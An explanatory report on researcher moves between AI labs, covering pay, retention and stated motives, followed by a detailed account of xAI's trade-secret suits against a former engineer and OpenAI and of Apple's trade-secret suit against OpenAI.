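Two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI after less than a month each, The Decoder (2025) reported, citing *Wired*. Business Insider counted at least eight departures from Meta's superintelligence team by late August 2025. But some of those people had worked at Meta for years before moving to OpenAI, so not all of them were new recruits who changed their minds. A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that the departures were normal.

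Ruoming Pang, whom Meta recruited from Apple with a reported $200 million package, stayed about seven months. OpenAI recruited him aggressively for months and hired him in early 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*, which relayed a report in The Information. If his stock vested on roughly the usual schedule, he gave up most of that package. He may have chosen to earn less, or OpenAI may have made up the loss. Nobody has published what it paid him.

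Jiahui Yu, one of the seven former OpenAI researchers in Zuckerberg's memo, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving Meta to start a company. He said he wanted to work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). 智东西 guessed from his importance to the lab that he had been among those with a $100 million package, but it had not seen a contract.

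Andrew Tulloch, who had joined Meta from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, followed in September. He had put off leaving until Meta launched a new set of models, according to a person briefed on the matter who is cited in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). His reasons are unknown. He might have waited out of loyalty to colleagues or to receive a payment tied to the launch.

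These departures do not show how often Meta's recruiting failed, because journalists report when a famous researcher leaves but rarely when one stays. Wang was still in charge of Meta's AI work in late August 2026, more than a year after he arrived.

The recruits also stayed long enough to release new models. In April 2026 Yu's team released Muse Spark, which handles both images and text and gave Meta the reasoning model it had lacked. The team then released models that generate images and video. In September Meta announced a family of open-source models and an assistant, also under the Muse name. Fifteen months after Altman predicted that Meta would soon move on to its "next flavor of the week", the company was still working on the project.

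### The offers people refused

Refusing an offer would be the best evidence that mission decides where a researcher works if outsiders knew what the researcher had turned down and what they kept by staying, but outsiders seldom do. The accounts of people at OpenAI refusing $300 million come from unnamed sources, and the account of Chen's direct reports refusing offers comes from Chen himself. The public does not know how much OpenAI stock any of these people already owned.

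Meta's approaches to Thinking Machines are slightly better documented. *Wired* reported in July 2025 that Meta had contacted more than a dozen people at the start-up, that one offer was worth over $1 billion across several years, and that nobody had accepted. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had made offers to only a handful of people and that the details were wrong, but he acknowledged one sizeable offer. Meta therefore admitted that somebody had turned down a great deal of money, even though it had a reason to deny it.

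*The Wall Street Journal* soon afterwards identified Tulloch as someone who had refused an offer from Meta, worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description too. Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025, on terms that neither side has disclosed, so his earlier refusal is not good evidence that money can't recruit researchers committed to a mission.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that summer that he would not match Meta's offers because it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He also said his employees were staying anyway. Zeki's figures for 2025 support that claim but don't explain why people stayed. Anthropic's stock was also gaining value rapidly, which may have given employees a financial reason to stay.

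### When OpenAI was the recruiter

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines with several former colleagues. In January 2026, three of its staff, including two co-founders, returned to OpenAI. OpenAI announced their return about an hour after Murati announced that one of them had left. Hiring three people from one small rival on the same day is a talent raid by ordinary standards, although all three were returning to a former employer.

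One of the two co-founders was Luke Metz. *Wired* reported that a source close to Thinking Machines had accused another of the three of sharing confidential information with competitors. The magazine could not verify the accusation. OpenAI had earlier compared Meta's hiring to a burglary, but now it defended its own recruit. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, told staff that OpenAI did not share the start-up's concerns. An anonymous accusation without public evidence is weak grounds for believing anything about the person, but this one shows how quickly a quarrel over leaving can become a quarrel over secrets.

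Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, then moved to Meta in August 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). It is hard to say when during those two years mission, rather than pay, decided where he worked.

A fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, left Thinking Machines in July 2026. She said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job, reasons that fit neither of Altman's categories. Days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites her case to argue that even well-funded start-ups can struggle to keep their founders.

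### Computing power, management and safety

Researchers told Axios that they cared about computing power, influence over what their lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. These are hard to separate from mission, because someone who believes AI will transform the world and wants to shape that change needs enough computing power and permission to use it.

DeepMind has lost researchers as its purpose has changed. Google has organised the lab increasingly around its Gemini models and made it harder for researchers to publish. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have now left. The change in mission seems to explain these departures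 better than money does. But the five current and former employees Nolan interviewed also mentioned cash from Meta and Microsoft, poor morale, and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before the two companies went public.

In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers within days of each other. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead the Gemini project, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion in a deal to bring back Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Both men were probably already rich, but Fortune (2026) considered money the simplest explanation for their moves, because stock in a company about to go public could make them far richer. Fortune also thought both had probably received the special, faster-vesting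 stock options that Google introduced to keep people from leaving for places like Meta.

Some of the clearest moves on principle have been over safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticised the company for putting products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic the same month. His stated reason is more believable than most because giving it publicly strained his relations with OpenAI. However, people with strong views do not always leave. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic challenging their companies from within, so high pay had evidently not secured their agreement.

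Another motive is fear that high pay won't last. Some researchers told Axios that they expect AI to take over more of the work of building AI, and that their skills may soon be worth less. That belief gives them a reason to take the money now, whatever they think of the employer. Even Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits are joining Anthropic for the pay, though that account comes from a single unnamed source.

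### What OpenAI did about its own pay

In August 2025, after Altman had promised a pay review, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving special awards to about 1,000 research and engineering staff, roughly a third of the company. The awards ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. OpenAI would pay them in instalments over two years, and anyone who left early would lose the remaining payments. That condition suggests OpenAI did not expect its mission alone to keep them.

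OpenAI also cut the time new employees wait before any of their stock vests from a year to six months in 2025, then abolished the wait that December, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. This does little to retain people, since a new recruit can now leave after a few months and keep some stock. It mainly helps with hiring, because it makes joining OpenAI less risky. The *Journal* also reported that OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee, far more than earlier technology start-ups had paid at a similar stage.

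Well before Meta's recruiting campaign, The Information reported that OpenAI was promising recruits $5 million to $10 million a year, mostly in stock. According to the report, recruits needed to join before a share sale closed because stock issued later would have less room to rise. OpenAI was also giving junior staff raises to keep rivals from hiring them away.

OpenAI had for years competed for researchers with the same tools as Meta, which undercuts Altman's contrast between the companies, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's staff don't care about its mission. The contrast is no more convincing when applied to individuals. By October 2025 about 630 former Meta employees worked at OpenAI, around a fifth of its staff, according to Parekh's *AI: 'Missionaries vs Mercenaries'*. Altman is unlikely to have thought that all of them changed character when they changed employers.

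Altman's words make more sense as an attempt to keep people. He wrote them to employees who had offers from Meta or knew someone who did, in a message that also promised a pay review and praised OpenAI's stock. Calling those who left mercenaries made leaving more embarrassing and cost OpenAI nothing. It is impossible to tell whether this persuaded anyone to stay, because the awards followed within weeks. OpenAI does not seem to have held the label against people who left, since it took Verma and Knight back less than two months after the memo.

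## What did xAI accuse its former engineers and OpenAI of, and why was the case against OpenAI dismissed?

OpenAI's leaders complained about Meta's hiring in memos and on a podcast but did not sue. xAI did sue when its employees began leaving for OpenAI that same summer. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and in September it sued OpenAI itself. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco heard both cases. She issued an emergency order against Li within five days. She dismissed the case against OpenAI twice because most of what xAI alleged concerned its former employees' conduct rather than OpenAI's.

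### The files Li allegedly copied

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and earned a doctorate in computer science from Stanford the same year. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he helped develop and train Grok, the company's AI model, and had access to every part of its technology. In June and July 2025 xAI helped him sell about $7 million of his shares. He received the last of the money on 25 July, and xAI says he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled that same day. He resigned three days later, having already accepted an offer from OpenAI with a start date of 19 August.

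xAI alleges that Li tried to hide the copying by deleting logs, and by renaming and compressing the files before he uploaded them. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything. xAI found the upload ten days later, during a routine review of its security logs, and demanded the files back that day.

Li met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August and brought a criminal defence lawyer. By xAI's account, he admitted orally and in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files on purpose and concealed what he had done. On 18 August he agreed to let experts copy and search his devices and accounts, but he did not supply the password for the most important account. xAI says he had changed it on the day its demand arrived, and that his lawyer said Li could not remember the new one. On 28 August xAI sued him for breach of contract, trade-secret misappropriation,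 fraud and breaking California's law on computer access.

A handwritten admission, if its contents match xAI's description, is far better evidence than most employers get. But a person can admit taking files without admitting that they contained trade secrets, and xAI did not claim that Li had admitted giving them to OpenAI. xAI described the files only in broad terms, as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features superior to ChatGPT's. Publishing more detail could have exposed the secrets it was trying to protect, but without that detail outsiders can't judge its claim that the files might save a competitor billions of dollars in research.

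### The restraining order

On 2 September, Lin signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). It required Li to give up control of his personal devices and online accounts within three business days, for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. He also had to list every place where he had kept confidential material, hand over his passwords, and help xAI recover any he had forgotten. The order covered only devices and accounts he had used since joining xAI, and he could buy new ones as long as he transferred nothing from the old ones.

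Li could not take any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss generative AI with those companies' employees, suppliers or customers, until xAI confirmed that he had none of its confidential information left. This ruled out most of the obvious jobs for someone with his training and gave xAI a large say in when the ban would end.

Lin's ban applied only until xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted. After that, Li could have joined OpenAI with everything he remembered about training Grok, although he would still have owed xAI a duty of secrecy. A judge applying the doctrine of inevitable disclosure might have kept him away for as long as what he remembered was useful to a competitor.

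Other parts of the order raised a problem under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. A list of every place where Li had stored xAI's files would help xAI recover them, but prosecutors could also use it to show that he had taken them. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that his lawyer raised this at the hearing, after conceding early on that Lin would issue some order. Lin gave Li until the next day to say which demands he would refuse on this ground, and asked both sides for written arguments on whether she should compel him anyway. She thought the bans on using the files, destroying evidence and working for a competitor did not raise the problem, because he could obey them without disclosing anything.

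The lawyer's concession was about the order and was not an admission that xAI's version of the facts was true. With a criminal inquiry reportedly open, Li had good reason not to give his own account publicly, so most of what outsiders know about his conduct comes from xAI, which sued him. The inquiry is also weak evidence by itself, since many investigations never lead to a charge.

The order was due to lapse on 7 October 2025 unless Lin or the two sides extended it. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never worked there. Reports on the OpenAI case from mid-2026 mention no trial, settlement or final judgment in Li's case. In February 2026, Lin wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She left room for such claims without deciding whether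 they were true.

### xAI's theory of a coordinated campaign

xAI filed its case against OpenAI on 24 September 2025, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), the law firm that represents OpenAI. It accused OpenAI of running a coordinated campaign to hire people who knew its secrets and to get the secrets through them. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI. Two of the eight, Li and an engineer named Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code at around the time they were arranging to move. Both had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

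xAI found the timing of Li's messages suspicious. The day before his alleged upload, the recruiter told him to expect a link, which xAI believed led to a cloud storage location. Around the time of one of his downloads, the recruiter answered a message from him with "nw!", apparently short for "no worries". xAI did not know what Li's message had said.

The allegations against Fraiture resemble those against Li, except that Fraiture did join OpenAI. xAI says that one day after he accepted OpenAI's offer, and about a month before he started in a similar role there, he wirelessly sent xAI's source code to a personal device. It also accuses him of taking a video of a meeting where Musk discussed the company's plans and contracts. OpenAI points out that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture deleted the code while on garden leave, when he was still on xAI's payroll but no longer working. If so, he no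 longer had that copy when he started at OpenAI. He could have studied the code before deleting it, but xAI did not allege facts showing that he had.

xAI did not make Fraiture a defendant in this case, in which OpenAI was the only one. It is unclear whether xAI took any separate action against him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) mentions a separate suit against just one former engineer, who had intended to join OpenAI and is evidently Li. A private arbitration would not show up in the court files, so xAI may have pursued Fraiture without the public hearing of it.

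### OpenAI's reply

In its answer of 2 October, OpenAI (2025) defended people's right to change employers, three months after its research chief had compared Meta's hiring to a break-in. It wrote that xAI's employees "are fleeing", and that many of them were not going to OpenAI. Within a few months, xAI had lost its general counsel, another senior lawyer and a founder who had led its engineering teams, and the chief executive of its subsidiary X had resigned. None of the four joined OpenAI. OpenAI attributed the departures to Musk's management, unmanageable hours and doubts about xAI's prospects, and noted that many people had left around the time that Grok published a series of antisemitic posts.

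These other departures weaken xAI's argument that the cluster of moves to OpenAI points to a conspiracy. If senior people were leaving xAI for all sorts of places, several could have joined the best-known company in the field without one. The other departures have no bearing on whether Li or Fraiture copied code.

In its most concrete rebuttal, OpenAI reproduced the recruiter's emails in its answer and said that the link led to an ordinary recruiting portal with documents about pay and benefits. It said Li could not upload anything to the portal or even download from it, and that xAI knew this before it sued because it had access to Li's email. xAI itself alleged that Li had put the code in a personal cloud account. The emails weakened the suggestion that OpenAI had given him somewhere to put it.

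OpenAI also denied xAI's claims about a former finance executive, whom xAI accused of leaving "as part of a corrupt bargain". OpenAI said the executive had no contact with it until several weeks after he left xAI, and that he left because he would not tolerate unlawful activity he had seen there. He had filed a demand for arbitration about this. OpenAI's answer does not prove these accusations.

As for motive, OpenAI wrote that xAI had designed the case to "bully and threaten" people who left and to discourage others from following them. It offered some evidence for this:

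- xAI had named five people in its original complaint whom, according to OpenAI, it accused of nothing except joining OpenAI.
- OpenAI's lawyers had asked xAI several times, before the suit, which information was missing, so that they could check whether any of it had reached OpenAI. They say that xAI did not reply, and that the company then filed a public complaint, which Musk promoted in a tweet.
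- xAI had obtained an emergency order against Li within days, but more than a week after suing OpenAI it had not asked for one against the company.

Some of this could have innocent explanations. xAI may have been reluctant to describe its secrets to a competitor it suspected of wanting them, and the order against Li already covered the code he had allegedly taken. Naming people who had only changed jobs is harder to explain as a way to protect source code.

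If OpenAI's account of the failed exchange between the lawyers is right, the two companies could have found out privately whether any xAI code had reached OpenAI, but they did not trust each other enough to do so. That distrust began before these departures, because Musk was already suing OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company. The xAI case is therefore a poor test of whether a fight over staff can create hostility between rivals.

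### How Lin reached her decision

A judge rules on a motion to dismiss before any evidence has been weighed at trial. She assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make it plausible, not merely possible, that the defendant broke the law. She gives no weight to bare conclusions, so xAI had to allege facts that would lead a reasonable person to think OpenAI had acquired xAI's secrets improperly.

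xAI amended its complaint in October 2025, which made OpenAI's first motion to dismiss moot, as Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* explains. OpenAI filed another. Lin set out her provisional views on 30 January 2026, four days before the hearing, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026).

She first considered OpenAI's own conduct. She concluded that xAI had not alleged enough facts to make it plausible that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used xAI's secrets, or that it had directed or encouraged xAI's employees to take the material. She found no indication in the timing of the downloads, the use of Signal or the "nw!" message that OpenAI had told anyone to take anything. People who are quietly looking for a new job have good reason to hide the conversation from their employer, whether or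 not they are also stealing.

xAI could still have won through vicarious liability, an employer's responsibility for what its employees do within the scope of their work. Lin quoted a ruling that she had made herself in July 2025, in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*. A company is not liable merely because a future employee stole secrets for its benefit. Either the company must use the secrets afterwards, or the employee must use them after starting work, within the scope of the job and at least partly for the employer's benefit. If the employee does that, the company can be liable even if it had forbidden it. xAI's lawyers could have read *Flexport* two months before they sued.

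Lin then went through the former employees. The table combines her notice with Courthouse News Service's account of her final order.

| Former employee | What xAI alleged | Why this did not support a claim against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Uploaded source code while OpenAI was recruiting him | He never worked at OpenAI |
| Fraiture | Copied source code and took a video of Musk before starting at OpenAI | xAI alleged no facts showing that he used either one there |
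| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked him to sign a certification as he left | People may be hostile to an employer they are leaving for many reasons |
| Two employees | Kept work chats on personal devices and shared information from them with an unidentified third party | xAI did not show that the information was a trade secret, or that they shared it for OpenAI's benefit as part of their jobs |
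| One employee | Tried to open an internal xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI | The attempt failed |
| Two employees | Left xAI for OpenAI | xAI described nothing specific that they had done |

Fraiture's was the closest case. He had allegedly taken source code, and he had gone to a similar job at a direct competitor, but Lin would not infer from this that the code had been useful to him. She wrote that if she allowed the claim, an employer would automatically face possible liability whenever it hired someone who had taken files from their last job, even if it knew nothing about the files and nobody ever used them. That would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

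Lin considered whether the new employer is also responsible when an engineer copies files, and did not excuse the engineer. A file that the engineer keeps at home has not effectively reached the employer. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* traces the rule to *Silvaco v. Intel*, a 2010 California decision, and connects it to the state's rejection of inevitable disclosure. In both situations, a company asks a court to treat likely future use as actual use.

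xAI had also sued under California's unfair competition law. Lin thought that the state's trade-secret statute displaced this claim, as OpenAI had argued. xAI replied that the hiring itself had harmed competition. But everything it had written about the hiring concerned hiring people in order to get secrets, and it gave no other reason why the recruitment was unlawful. xAI could not use state law to sue over a talent raid that was not also a theft.

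At the hearing on 3 February, Lin questioned whether xAI had plausibly alleged that OpenAI directed anyone to steal, according to Daily Journal's *Judge signals skepticism toward xAI trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026). She dismissed the complaint on 24 February, writing that "[n]otably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." She acknowledged xAI's allegations that several employees had taken confidential information at around the same time and that two of them had been messaging the same recruiter, but she did not think these alone made it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged the employees.

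xAI's early success against Li had made this harder. Beck Reed Riden notes that OpenAI revoked Li's offer after the restraining order, so he never had a chance to use the code in a job there, and xAI could not argue that he had. It would have been reckless for xAI to let an engineer start work at a competitor with its source code in his possession merely to build a better lawsuit. Even so, a lab that acts quickly to contain a leak may lose its case against the competitor by doing so.

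### The presentation

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to file an amended complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she refused on 9 March. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she told the company it should have investigated before suing.

xAI did have a real difficulty, since it could not yet demand OpenAI's records. But it had more to work with than most plaintiffs do. It had examined some of Li's devices, it had seen at least some of his messages with the recruiter, and OpenAI says that it could read his email. If OpenAI had asked Li in writing for source code, xAI had a better chance than most of finding the request.

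xAI's next complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li had allegedly given while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was after secrets connected with Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025. OpenAI had already said in October that the presentation never took place and that the evidence would show this "unequivocally". Lin had to assume that it did take place.

She dismissed the new complaint on 15 June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* summarises the ruling as saying that xAI had at most described a company passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the DTSA.

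The presentation did not prevent dismissal, partly because of its timing. xAI's original complaint dated it to 13 July, 12 days before the alleged upload, when Li was still an xAI engineer and would have been describing work he had learned about legitimately. If he revealed a secret, he broke his duty to xAI. But OpenAI would be liable only if its interviewers knew, or had reason to know, that they were hearing a secret he had no right to share.

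Interviewers usually have no such reason. Almost every candidate for a research job talks about past work, and an interviewer who asks how someone fixed an unstable training run wants to learn how they think. The answer may mix published methods, general skill and a real trade secret, with nothing to mark which is which. Bloomberg Government describes Lin's ruling as concerning questions put to a "new hire", but Li was still a candidate. The reasoning applies at least as well to candidates, since an employer can't assess them without asking what they have done.

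xAI could fairly answer that OpenAI's interviewers are not ordinary listeners. They train models for a living, they know what their competitors have published, and they might recognise an unpublished method when they hear one. This is probably xAI's best argument, but it would prove too much. If expertise alone gave an interviewer reason to know that a secret was being revealed, an AI lab could hardly interview anyone from another lab. Lin would probably have needed something more specific, such as an interviewer asking for the settings of an unreleased model, or a candidate warning that a slide was confidential and being told to go on.

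Lin did not let xAI try a third time. She thought another amendment would be "futile" because the claims lacked a substantial enough connection to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI beats xAI trade secret suit as US judge calls amending claims futile* (Swift, 2026). The dismissal was "with prejudice", which means xAI cannot file the same claims again unless a higher court revives them.

### What the dismissal leaves open

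Lin found that OpenAI would not be liable even if xAI's factual allegations were true. She did not decide whether Li copied xAI's code, whether the presentation happened, whether Fraiture looked at the files before he deleted them, or whether the material qualified as trade secrets. She also did not decide whether OpenAI's systems contained xAI's code, because a complaint alone cannot settle that.

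Both companies have described the case in stronger terms than the ruling supports. After the June decision, OpenAI repeated its February statement that the lawsuit was "yet another front in Mr. Musk's ongoing campaign of harassment", Reuters reported. Lin found the complaint legally inadequate, but she did not find that xAI had sued in order to harass anyone. xAI accused OpenAI of running a campaign to steal its secrets, but after three versions of the complaint, xAI had not alleged facts that would make that accusation plausible.

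That failure is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, though less than a verdict would be. xAI had a strong incentive to put its best material into those complaints, and it had unusual access to one of the two main engineers. If OpenAI had openly solicited source code from Li, xAI would probably have found some trace of it. The failure is much weaker evidence against less visible forms of use, such as an engineer remembering a rival's training recipe and never writing down where it came from.

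### The appeal and the request for fees

xAI gave notice on 13 July 2026 that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Its opening brief followed in August. According to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026), xAI argues that Lin wrongly discounted allegations from former xAI employees that supported its account. It also says that she set "an impossibly high bar for pleading trade secret claims" and gave bad actors a guide to avoiding liability.

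Other companies have met the standard, mostly by finding outward signs that a competitor was using their trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden describes several California cases. The software company Autodesk survived a motion to dismiss because a competitor's product had the same odd bugs as its own. The self-driving company WeRide won a preliminary injunction after a rival demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a WeRide employee left. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. The rival had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, the position WeRide's code was written for.

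An AI lab would struggle to produce evidence like this because leading models improve every few months, so a sudden advance proves little. xAI's complaint that the legal standard is too high is therefore more persuasive for AI labs than for most other companies. It is less persuasive as a criticism of Lin, who applied an existing rule. The appeals judges will consider the legal question afresh. The brief is the latest reported step in the appeal.

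On the day xAI gave notice of the appeal, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, arguing that the suit "should never have been filed". To recover the costs, OpenAI has to show that xAI sued in bad faith, which The Next Web notes takes considerably more than showing that xAI lost twice before the same judge. OpenAI argues that xAI sued to discourage its employees from joining a rival, not to protect legitimate secrets, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).

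OpenAI's claim that xAI sued in bad faith has some support. xAI published the names of people it didn't accuse of anything, and it asked for six months to look for facts after it had already sued. But xAI also had reason to worry. It said one of its engineers had confessed in writing to taking its files on his way to OpenAI, and the evidence against him was strong enough for Lin to restrain him. xAI might have sued OpenAI out of honest suspicion, spite or both, and a judge would have to work out which. The fee request was still undecided in the latest reports. The money would be trivial for either company, but a finding of bad faith would mean a judge had backed OpenAI's claim that xAI used the courts to frighten its own staff.

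## When does hiring from a rival become theft of its secrets?

Lin dismissed xAI's case because xAI could not connect OpenAI itself to what OpenAI's recruits had allegedly taken. On 10 July 2026, less than a month after her second ruling, Apple sued OpenAI in the same federal district and alleged several such connections. Apple's case concerns consumer hardware rather than model training. It accuses OpenAI of stealing secrets about how to design and manufacture products like the iPhone so that OpenAI can sell its own AI devices. Edward Davila, the San Jose judge hearing the case, has been more receptive to Apple than Lin was to xAI.

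More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI by both companies' count, but that does not by itself prove theft. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, pointed out that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is legal in California. He thought OpenAI would have a problem if those people had brought confidential documents and it was using them. Apple's own lawyer later told Davila that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples" among the 400.

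### What Apple alleges

Apple sued OpenAI, the device start-up io Products and two former Apple employees (Apple, 2026). Tang Tan worked at Apple for 24 years and ran product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. He then co-founded io, which OpenAI bought for about $6.5 billion, and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Chang Liu (not the Li in xAI's case) was an iPhone electrical engineer who moved to OpenAI in January 2026.

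Apple says Tan told job candidates who still worked at the company to bring "actual parts", including batteries, circuit boards and samples of back glass in different colours, to "show and tell" sessions at their interviews. OpenAI allegedly also asked candidates for slides, prototypes and design files from their recent work. One candidate wrote that he "didn't know we could take those from the office".

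Tan allegedly used Apple's internal code names to ask about unannounced products. Apple says one candidate downloaded files and took screenshots about a confidential project in the hours before an interview, and that Tan then asked about that project.

The code names bear on whether the interviewer had reason to know he was hearing a secret. Someone who asks about an unannounced product by its code name has such a reason, especially if he once signed the same confidentiality agreement as the candidate. The parts are harder to judge because Apple does not specify whether they came from products already on sale, which anyone may buy and take apart.

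Liu's alleged conduct is closer to ordinary theft. Apple says he kept a work laptop when he left, and told a colleague within hours that he still had "another computer". About two and a half weeks later he found that a software fault still let him into Apple's network storage. He wrote "LOL" to the colleague and called it "so funny". Over the following weeks he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a collection of technical material more than a thousand pages long. Apple also accuses him of advising the colleague, who was applying to OpenAI, how to copy files without alerting the security team.

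Apple's main allegation that OpenAI used its trade secrets involves one of its metal-finishing suppliers. Apple says OpenAI had this supplier carry out a secret multi-step process and misled it into believing Apple had agreed. OpenAI also allegedly approached another supplier with questions about batteries and power components that only an Apple insider would have known to ask.

Apple also accuses OpenAI of helping recruits avoid Apple's exit checks. Tan and his colleagues allegedly gave them an internal Apple document about security procedures for departing employees and advised them not to reveal where they were going. That advice may be innocent, since people commonly keep quiet about a new job and a company can walk them out the same day if they disclose it, but circulating a confidential security document is harder to explain.

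Nearly all of this comes from server logs and from messages left on Apple's own devices. Apple concedes that it has "virtually no visibility" into what happened inside OpenAI, so its account is much more detailed about how people obtained information than about what OpenAI did with it.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI denied all of Apple's allegations. In August it asked Davila to dismiss the suit, arguing that Tan's interviews followed industry standards and that Liu had been trying to help a former colleague, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). It also accused Apple of quoting messages selectively.

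OpenAI published messages of its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires back at Apple's trade secret lawsuit with chat logs* describes Apple employees contacting Liu repeatedly, from his last day onwards, with technical questions and requests for help finding internal files. If Liu opened Apple's files to answer those questions, he was helping Apple and not acting on OpenAI's behalf, which would help OpenAI in particular.

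The messages do not explain everything. A former colleague can't authorise someone outside the company to enter its network, and requests for help would not explain advice on avoiding the security team. OpenAI, like Apple, chose which messages to publish.

Apple and OpenAI disagree about whether they could have settled the matter privately. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February to ask what precautions it was taking and received no reply. According to BGR's *OpenAI Fires Back At Apple Over Trade Secret Lawsuit*, OpenAI answered that Apple's lawyers had not contacted the right person. OpenAI wrote in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it would have been happy to clarify things before the suit. In the xAI case, OpenAI made a similar complaint, saying that its lawyers had written and heard nothing back.

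### What the judge has ordered

Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reported that on 3 August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI, Tan and Liu from acquiring, using or disclosing its secrets while the case continued. Apple also widened its accusations to at least 11 more former employees. OpenAI called the new accusations vague and said it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets, so an injunction was unnecessary.

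Apple then asked for early discovery, in which each side must give the other its relevant records. Davila granted part of the request on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Discovery Order in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that the defendants had to answer a limited set of requests quickly, and that Apple could question three individuals and a representative of OpenAI and io under oath. Davila called Apple's concerns about preserving some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

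These orders gave Apple something xAI never got, which was access to OpenAI's records while a motion to dismiss was still undecided.

At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) notes that this would be his first substantive ruling in the case. To get an injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair. Davila therefore seems to think that at least part of Apple's case is strong. But he said Apple's proposal to inspect every device and storage system that held its secrets was a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the company would examine only a small number of people.

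At the same hearing, OpenAI voluntarily promised not to use the disputed material while the case was pending, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Mendes (2026) in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, adds that OpenAI agreed to make forensic images of 14 employees' devices. These are exact copies of a device's storage, and they can preserve traces of deleted files. If OpenAI has none of Apple's secrets, as it maintains, the promise barely restricts it. The images could hurt it more, because they may show whether that claim is true.

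Later that month Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

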